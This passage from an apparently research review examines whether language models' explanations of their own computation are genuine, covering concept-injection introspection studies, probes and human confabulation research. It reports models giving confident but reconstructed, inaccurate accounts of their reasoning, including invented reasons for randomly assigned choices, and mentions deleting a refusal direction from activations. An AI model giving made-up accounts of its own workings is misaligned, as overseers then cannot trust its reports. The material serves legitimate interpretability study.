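| By carrying | The school method | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| By an estimate and a last digit | The school method | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| By an estimate and a last digit | Its own method | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The first two networks add in different ways but have the same loss. The third has by far the highest loss because it accurately describes its own method, and that description doesn't match the text it is predicting.

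The adjustments themselves follow the same pattern. They start from the effect of each word's score $z_w$ on the loss, which is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w} = p_w - y_w$$

where $y_w$ is 1 for the word on the page and 0 for every other word. At a probability of 0.2, training pushes the score of "carried" up with a strength of 0.8 and pushes every alternative down in proportion to its probability. How the network adds appears nowhere in the formula. Over many texts, the pushes balance once the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 70 out of 100 such explanations continue with "carried", the average loss is lowest at a probability of 0.7.

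The third step of the argument needs qualifying, because a model uses the same weights to add and to explain. Training on explanations can adjust weights throughout the network, including any part of the adding circuit that helped predict "carried". To predict whether a worked solution will mention a carry, a model has to detect whether the sum has one. This training could therefore leave information about carries inside the network, which may be part of what Yan's probes detected in Llama. But it doesn't force the network to use that information when it produces its own answer.

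Later training doesn't obviously correct this. Developers then train models on responses that people or other models prefer, and these judges see the model's account but not its activations. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people readily accept explanations that fit their expectations, so a judge who learned to carry at school has no reason to mark down a model for saying "I carried the 1".

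### Incentive and access

People often confuse two claims about why models' accounts are unreliable. One is that training gives a model no incentive to report its computation. The other is that a model has no access to its computation when it writes the account. The first can be true even if the second is false, because a model with access could still give a standard explanation.

The argument from training supports the claim that models have no incentive to report their computation, but not the claim that they have no access to it, since the argument would apply equally to a network that kept a perfect record of every step. Whether a model has access depends on its architecture, and this affects what developers could do about reconstructed accounts. If the information is available, a change in training might be enough to get it into the account, but otherwise no training on accounts can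 make them depend on the computation.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that language models cannot explain how they produced their answers. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, by predicting one token after another. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, weights or activations behind the answer. If the model can't draw on that information while it writes the explanation, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect it. Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but still doesn't give the explanation any basis in the mechanism. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to explain.

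The argument here depends on the "if". The run that writes $E$ is new, but it can also read the keys and values that the program stored while the model produced $O$, which Sarkar doesn't discuss. His argument is stronger for the training data, because a model cannot look up the texts it learned from.

### What later passes can read

The stored record is partial, because late results become available only in the late layers of a new pass. For example, if a feature for "the sum ends in 5" appears at layer 25 of a 40-layer network, any later pass can look it up from layer 26 onwards, which leaves 15 layers to turn it into a word. A result that appears at layer 39 leaves only one layer. Whatever layer 40 adds reaches later passes only through the token that the program picks.

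The record also supports claims about intermediate results better than claims about how they were computed. It holds the state of the residual stream at each layer, where the outputs of different components have already been added together. It leaves out the activity of individual neurons inside an MLP and which components read from which. A later pass might therefore find both "about 92" and "ends in 5" in the record, but it would have to infer that one was an estimate and the other a separate calculation.

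*Latent Introspection* shows that a model's stored keys and values can carry information that is not in the visible text. Researchers added a vector standing for a concept, such as death or programming, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The wording of the first turn was fixed in advance, so the visible text was the same with and without the vector, and any difference in the model's reply had to come from the stored keys and values.

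With a plain question, an injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could read its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Readings from the middle and late layers also showed a strong "yes" signal that faded before the output. So the model could carry information about its earlier states and still answer "no" by default, which the claim about access rules out.

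An injected concept is much easier to detect than a trace of addition, because the researchers applied it strongly, across 22 layers and a whole turn of text. The experiment refutes the claim that a model's account could never depend on its earlier activations, but it doesn't show that Haiku's account did. Sarkar also makes a more modest claim, that explanations of this kind don't work at present, which the experiment doesn't refute. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat his argument about access but conclude only that genuine introspection is "unlikely".

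### Whether training makes models keep notes

Training could in principle lead a model to store information for later use. The activations at one position affect the loss at that position and at every later position that attends to them. If a record of how the model reached 95 helped it predict later text, training would strengthen that record.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why models already contain useful information about upcoming text. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information that doesn't help with the next token because it will be useful at a later position. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help with the next token happen to help with later ones too. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained models "myopically", so that errors at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier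 ones. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. The results on ordinary language pointed more towards breadcrumbs, though pre-caching increased with model size.

A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The study used a simple map trained to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from the activations at one position. The more a feature looked like a product of pre-caching, the less the map relied on it.

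Five tokens is much shorter than an explanation of several dozen, so neither study establishes what a model stores about a sum. But the studies suggest that any traces of the addition exist because they helped produce 95. Later passes may be able to use these traces, although nothing has shaped them into a record of the method.

### When accurate accounts could arise anyway

The claim that training gives no incentive for accuracy can also be disputed, because knowing its own workings might help a model with something that training does reward. For example, a model that detects that its estimate was unreliable could recheck the sum and get more answers right. To support this, researchers would need to find accounts that become more accurate during training even though they are never scored, and evidence that these accounts are based on whatever causes the behaviour.

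*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports both in a narrow setting. The researchers invented 100 characters with hidden preferences, such as Gregor Samsa, who weighs noise, price and three other attributes when he buys a washing machine. The weights were random, so no one could guess them from common sense. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B only to make each character's choices, then asked it in a separate conversation to state the weights as numbers.

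After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, even though the training never included a statement of weights. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but their statements didn't become accurate. For the 4B and 8B models, the correlation between stated and implied weights was negative.

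The difference seems to lie in where the information is stored in the network. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version of the model responded five or six layers earlier than the first. They suspect that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could reach them. A test on Qwen3-14B supports this. Training all 40 layers produced inaccurate statements, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made them much more accurate.

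These experiments never rewarded accurate reporting, yet accuracy still changed with access. That counts against inferring that a model can't report accurately just because training doesn't reward it. But the preferences were few and simple, and the statements described how much each attribute influenced a choice, not a procedure.

Post-training could also reward accurate accounts directly. This would require a training signal that depends on what caused the answer, but the usual signals depend only on whether the answer is right or the reply reads well. Zhou and colleagues made suitable labels by removing a suggestion and asking again, though these measure only whether the suggestion influenced the answer. Some abilities may also arise in post-training without anyone aiming for them. *Latent Introspection* reports that one group found this for the detection of injected concepts.

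### When the human account becomes the procedure

A model that writes "carry the 1" before it answers can then use those words to work out the answer. In that case, imitating human explanations may make the explanation true, because the model is following the method it describes. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that later steps depend on the written carry in the way the school method requires.

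*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines this in three successive published versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first was trained to imitate example responses, the second was also trained on preferences between responses, and the third was also trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. To test how much a written passage mattered, the study blocked attention to it from all later positions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Passages that applied a carry mattered more in the second and third versions than in the first, while passages that restated the problem mattered little in all three.

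When the three versions had to answer from one another's reasoning, all of them did best with the third version's. The third was also the only version whose accuracy rose significantly when it wrote out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points, though this gain was not significantly different from the first version's. The second version relied on its carry statements about as much as the third did but had no comparable gain in accuracy, so relying on written steps doesn't guarantee that they help.

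Much less had changed inside the network. Probes could read the carries about equally well in the first and third versions. The study then altered the model's activations to try to make it continue as if a carry had been 1 instead of 0, or the reverse. In 64 test pairs, the better of two methods produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the third version and 1.6% in the first, while the other method never produced it. Training had changed how the model used written carries, but the experiments did not show that the carries inside the network controlled its answers.

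Blocking a passage shows that later steps need it, but editing a written carry is a more exact test of whether a model uses the school method. If a researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0", the next digit should drop by one and the other digits should stay the same. A model that passes this test across many sums is using the school method, at least in its written steps.

### What reconstruction predicts

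If Haiku's account is a reconstruction, the model should describe its own method much as it describes a person's. Researchers could ask it how it got the answer and how a pupil would get it, then compare the replies over many sums. The comparison is informative only where the two methods differ, since otherwise a reconstruction could also be accurate. For instance, Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their models described their choices better than chance before any training on the characters. They suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions.

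Another model shown the same conversation should also give the same account. In a similar test, Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between model families, and most of the predictive benefit remained. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied the same logic to tasks in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models, so success on these tasks is not evidence that the models consulted their activations. But a model that shows no self-knowledge when predicting labels could still have some to draw on in its accounts.

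The most telling prediction is that a reconstructed account should stay the same when researchers alter the circuit behind the answer. If it did, they would need to check that the alteration had worked. If the account changed, they would need to make the usual comparison with random alterations.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the alteration was random. Models played a game that involved a secret choice among ten options. When nothing in the conversation had settled the choice, their answers to later questions about it were spread across the ten. The researchers then used random sampling to pick an option and added it to the conversation, and the models gave reasons for whichever option had come up. Because the draw was random, no reason in the network can have singled out that option, so the models must have found their reasons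 afterwards. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason at the start, the models reported the supplied reason.

Atkinson and colleagues looked instead for a cause shared by the behaviour and the report. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. A model can reconstruct an account without such overlap, so measuring the overlap is a promising way to distinguish reconstructions from reports that share a cause with the behaviour, without relying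 on the content of the report.

No one appears to have published any of these tests for a model's account of how it did a sum. Reconstruction is the best available explanation of "I carried the 1" because it explains both the error and why the error sounds so human, but this is still an inference in Haiku's case.

### People who explain their own choices

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a similar problem in people. They argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain themselves using shared theories about what would make anyone act that way. On this view, an onlooker with the same theories could give much the same explanation.

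In their best-known experiment (summarised in Wu 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*), people chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people cited differences they thought they saw. Quality is a sensible reason for choosing stockings, just as carrying is a sensible way to add.

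The experiment is weak evidence about any one person, because the effect of position shows up only across the whole group. Someone who took the rightmost pair might have taken it anywhere in the row, and had no way to observe the effect. Later work also limits the conclusion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on experiments in which misleading feedback swayed people's reports most when their internal evidence was weak. This suggests that people combine several sources when they report on themselves, and that they may know what information they used without knowing how they used it. The same distinction between content and procedure applies to models' accounts.

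Experiments on *choice blindness* get people to explain choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked for reasons. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had turned down. In experiments on moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

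Wu repeated the design with 50 people who compared pairs of AI-written answers. In four trials per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected, and participants noticed 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called "morning star". When the other answer was shown instead, the participant praised it as specific and accurate and cited a detail that appeared only in that answer.

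Wu cites pupil measurements which suggest that some people register a swap without reporting it. In his own study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications fitted the original choice even though the participant had reported nothing wrong. Participants may also have had weak preferences to begin with, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. And people who can invent reasons for a choice they didn't make may still explain their real choices accurately.

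### Where the comparison breaks down

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats models' explanations of their answers as similar to people's explanations of their remarks, because both refer to the subject matter rather than to activations or neural activity. That is true, but Haiku would not have to list its activations to describe its method correctly. A person who adds on paper can correctly say "I carried the 1" without knowing anything about neurons.

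The shared theories are about people, so they are also more likely to be right about people than about models. Someone who learned to carry digits at school often does carry them when adding. A model learns the same theory from human text, but it may not add the way the writers do.

Models also differ from people in how much they rely on memory. A person in the face experiment has to remember the original choice to catch the swap, while a model can reread it in the conversation. Wu ran a version of the choice blindness experiment on fifteen models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, which is unsurprising because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. In another version, the models had first given only a bare label, "A" or "B". DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate then rose from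 1.5% to 51.7%. The label was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 failed to use information it had access to.

Researchers can also rerun a model with one internal state changed, which lets them directly test a claim about why it gave a particular answer. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of people in their stockings experiment.

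## Whether models notice changes made inside them

Checking a model's account of its own computation requires knowing what the computation was. For 36+59, finding this out took an attribution graph and 10,000 test sums, and parts of the result are still uncertain. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a model's activations themselves and then asking the model what happened. They know the right answer because they know what they changed, where and how strongly. As in *Latent Introspection*, the visible text is the same with and without the change, so only the model's internal states can reveal the change until it affects the words the model is writing.

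### How concept injection works

Lindsey introduced the usual method, *concept injection*, and tried it on nine Claude models. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Ask the model to tell you about bread, and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a vector that stands for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
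3. While the model reads this question and writes its reply, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer.
4. Repeat the conversation without adding anything, as a control run.

If $v$ is the vector for bread and $\alpha$ is the injection strength, the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes to

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The control runs are essential, because a model that always claimed to detect a thought would be right about every injection.

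Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept or a closely related one, and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model infers the change from words it has already written. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

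Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection had the right strength and came about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 control runs, so their true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting an injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". With stronger injections, the injected concept dominated the reply, and at very high strengths the text was often garbled.

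To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. It did not say yes more often. The model also still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials when told it could discuss any concept after saying no, which suggests that it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just to talk about the injected concept.

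Opus 4.1 also reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which have no particular meaning. To have this effect, these vectors had to be as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words but may really have detected a change.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

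Lindsey's 20% figure combines detecting an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injecting 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 53.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 31.7%. Neither model named the concept in more than 13.9% of cases at any layer, even though the grader accepted related words, such as "weather" for "lightning".

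Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control runs and Llama had 50. Zero false alarms in 30 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies, so they overstate how often an injection leads to a usable report.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. The grading counted related guesses as right, which partly explains why the wrong ones were unrelated to the injected concept. Even with this grading, right answers were rare. Lindsey had already seen "apple" among the frequent answers of a Claude variant that sometimes reported thoughts in control runs, where nothing had been injected.

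Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that models detect *that* something has happened and then guess *what* it was. Three further experiments support them:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept word, so that the model could read it. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection just before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.
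- They measured where in the reply the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, while right ones came after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

On this view, the right word often appears in the reply because the injected vector keeps pushing the model towards it during writing. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in that there is a real signal that something is odd but an invented explanation of what it is.

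Part of the detection rate also comes from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, they also made it claim to feel hands in 29% of trials and agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model, whose conversation it had only read, as in itself. At some earlier layers, though, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these claims, so this tendency doesn't explain all of its detections.

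### A default "no" that injections can switch off

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not fully independent confirmation of his results, but the model comes from a different company.

The researchers found features in the later layers, which they call *gates*, that promote the answer "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection, so by default the model answers that it has not detected a thought. Layers just after the injection contain hundreds of thousands of other features, called *evidence carriers*, that become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular topics, such as geology for an injection of "granite", and others to general signs of surprise in text. Together they suppress the gates, and once the gates are weak enough,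 the model can answer "Yes".

Interventions support this account. When the researchers kept the injection but reset the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

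Naming the concept depended less on the gates than detecting it did. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the concept. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates untouched and 46.2% with them reset. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that models detect and name a concept in different ways.

The study found that one direction explains a good deal of which concepts models detect, but detection can't be explained only by some concept vectors happening to point in a single direction that promotes "yes". If it could, reversing a vector that the model detects should make detection fail. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors and then the same difference reversed. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs.

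### Where the ability comes from

Models do not have this ability after learning to predict text. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control runs and about as often when there was an injection. Macar and colleagues then tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. The table shows how much more often each version reported a thought with an injection than without one:

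| Training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Published version trained to imitate example responses | −11.5 |
| Published version further trained on preferences | +9.8 |
| The researchers' own training on preferences | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected responses shuffled | +0.6 |
| The researchers' own training to imitate the preferred responses | −13.5 |

The preference training was direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The ability to notice injected thoughts seems to come from this comparison, because training the model only to imitate the better responses did not help. The subject of the responses made little difference. None of the training was about injected thoughts, so the ability arose as a side effect.

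Post-training also seems to suppress this ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and researchers can remove much of this behaviour by deleting one direction from the activations. When Macar and colleagues did this to Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to add to the model at all times. This raised the detection rate for injections of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, without any false alarms.

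These results fit the signal that *Latent Introspection* found in the middle layers of a Qwen model that answered "no". Lederman and Mahowald found the same signal in much larger models. When these models answered "no" after an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control runs, then fell again near the output.

### Eight smaller models at chance

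Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report changes made inside them. Ferrara altered the residual stream, an attention head or a feature while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. In matched "sham" runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything.

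If $g$ is a score for how strongly a reply indicates a change, the models' performance is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

A model that gives the same reply every time produces only ties and scores 0.5. One that detected 20% of changes and never raised a false alarm would score 0.60. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. For a model that answers yes or no and never raises a false alarm, an advantage that small would mean detecting fewer than 0.3% of the changes. The result nearly rules out occasional successes like Claude's.

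The activations still contained information about the changes. Linear probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. At the last layer before the answer, probes made no errors on new cases. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some of this information also reached the output. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence when Ferrara had altered it, and its confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

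A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the directions used were absent from its training, so the test could detect the ability where it existed. Ferrara concludes that the other models fail somewhere between the internal state and putting it into words. Training can evidently correct this failure, but Singh and colleagues caution that it may do so by installing a mechanism for this one task rather than revealing a general ability to introspect.

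### Finding the altered sentence

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a probe's success means the model was close to being able to report the change itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, they showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations for one of them. The model then had to say which sentence's activations they had changed. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, and a general tendency to say yes wouldn't improve the score.

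The researchers followed the model through its pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In their main setting, the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and they added it at the first layer:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

So the information was easy to find long before the model could report it. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model saw none. The researchers also chose this setting after trying many others.

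A probe could even find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before any training. In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues used three networks with random weights and gave them no question to answer. With a vector eight times the typical length, a probe just after the list was right 31.5% of the time, and 256 tokens later it was still right 21.5% of the time. When they blocked attention from the altered sentence, the trace at later positions disappeared.

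Attention carries a trace of the change even through an untrained network, which has nothing that could count as self-knowledge. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model is close to reporting what the probe detects. This finding also makes Ferrara's gap between activations and reports less surprising, because a model can contain information without having learned to put it into words.

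OLMo learned to locate the altered sentence without preference training, whereas the base models that Macar and colleagues tested couldn't say whether there had been an injection. One possible reason is that a model can locate the altered sentence just by comparing the nine sentences with one another, but it needs some standard for what is normal to say whether anything has happened.

### Something injected, or something unusual?

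In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" can't show which of the two the model detected. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. In this "gaslight" condition, they put a passage before the question saying, for example, that the model was obsessed with sushi and had to bring it up in every reply.

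When the models could report only an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B roughly reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled many manipulated prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt, but never in control runs.

The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The models still couldn't reliably tell it from an injection. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

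| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because after an injection the model chose the two kinds of intervention about equally often. But in the same table, the model said "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. It also missed most of the manipulated prompts, although it could have found them by reading. Some of its errors may therefore come from using the three answers badly, and such errors are weak evidence about what it can detect internally.

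The objection is also limited because Singh and colleagues, as they acknowledge, could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models performed well above chance at naming the word as a "thought" while also copying the sentence correctly. This suggests that they don't simply mistake an injection for text, but the experiment doesn't test whether they can tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

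Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, a model need register no more about its own state than that a thought is unusual in its context. Lederman and Mahowald also count detecting an anomaly as introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states *as* its own states. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. Its reports could be reliable, but nobody would say that it monitors itself. They therefore say that even a model that passed their three-way test might not be introspecting in the strong sense.

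The circuit in Gemma doesn't settle the matter. Its gates respond to injections in many directions, as they would if the circuit were a general detector of anything unusual. Testing whether manipulated prompts suppress the same gates would be useful.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different models, questions and kinds of alteration:

| Study | Model | Question | With the alteration | Without it |
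|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Is there an injected thought, and about what? | About 20% detected and named | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | The same | Up to 53.9% detected, 13.9% named | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | The same | Up to 31.7% detected, 12.9% named | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | The same | 39.0% detected | 0% |
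| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Did the researcher inject a thought? | 10.9% detected | 0% |
| Ferrara | Eight models up to 15B | Did your computation change? | AUROC 0.5007 | (included in the score) |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, base version | Which of nine sentences did we alter? | 37.7% or 89.6% right, depending on the layer | (guessing gives 11.1%) |

Model size can't fully explain Ferrara's result, although the clearest positive findings come from models with at least 27 billion parameters. Hahami and colleagues, whose test Rubin and colleagues adapted, report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found the altered sentence 88% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. Small models may be able to locate a change but not to say whether one occurred.

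Detection depends heavily on the strength of the injection. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength and 39.0% at twice that strength. Too strong an injection stops a model from answering coherently, so a model can report injections only within a limited range of strengths, which differs between models and concepts. Strength values can't be compared between studies, because Macar and colleagues multiply a concept vector at its natural length, while Rubin and colleagues multiply the length of a typical activation.

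The layer and the wording also matter. Rubin and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected the vector a few layers later, and a document about introspection greatly changed the results in *Latent Introspection*. Most of the positive figures come from the best layer or strength the researchers found. Ferrara instead pooled thousands of trials, and calibrated the strength of the alteration in only two of the eight models. The findings are therefore compatible if the ability is real but narrow, appearing only in some models under favourable conditions. Running Ferrara's test on the large models and with the best settings from the other studies would show whether this is so, but nobody has done it yet.

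### From a disturbance to a procedure

Reliably detecting injections would not enable a model to explain how it added 36 and 59. The circuit in Gemma responds to unusual activations, but Haiku normally adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, so such a circuit would have nothing to detect. Even with a perfect detector of this kind, a model could correctly report that nobody had interfered with it and still incorrectly report that it had carried the 1.

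Naming an injected concept is closer to what a process account needs, since such an account has to say what the intermediate results were, but the evidence that models can do it is weaker. *Latent Introspection* used nine concepts and measured how much the model's answers revealed about which one the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The model's answers gave 0.61 bits, or 1.05 when the prompt included the document about introspection. *Latent Introspection* takes this as evidence against the idea that the model detects only generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising it as the injected one. Also, "bread" is a single item of content, while a description of addition would have to identify several and say how the model got from one to the next. None of these experiments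 asked for that. Whether models can report contents that arise without an injection is a separate question.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes nearest to a process account, because it concerns why a model wrote something. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but injected the vector for bread into the activations before the word. This time the model said the word was intentional. The visible text before each explanation was the same, so the model's explanation depended on its earlier activations. The second explanation was false, since Lindsey had written the word both times.

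## Which internal contents a model can put into words

A model's account of how it computed an answer has to report contents that the model produced itself, such as an estimate of a sum, rather than contents that researchers injected. The strongest evidence that models can report some of these is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identify a small part of the activations that feeds both the model's reports and its silent reasoning, and find that much of its other processing bypasses this part. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

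### The Jacobian lens

A model's token scores come from multiplying its final vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. Researchers can apply the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, a method called the *logit lens*, but those layers partly use different coordinates, so the result is often noise. The *Jacobian lens* first estimates what an earlier vector tends to lead to at the last layer:

1. Run the model on a text and take the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
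2. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the last-layer vector at that position and at every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by the averaged table and then by $W_U$, and rank the tokens by score.

In symbols, the averaged table and the reading are

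$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. Because $t'$ includes later positions, the lens picks up words the model may say later as well as the next one.

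Averaging across texts separates what a representation means from how the model uses it in a particular text. In a question about a spider's legs, for example, the representation of "spider" makes the word "eight" more likely, but in most other texts it doesn't. Averaging leaves the effect that the texts share, which is to make the model more likely to say "spider".

### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these vectors one could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. The *J-space* is the set of activations that have the form

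$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad |S| \leq k,\quad c_i \geq 0$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, the $c_i$ are their strengths, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Any activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

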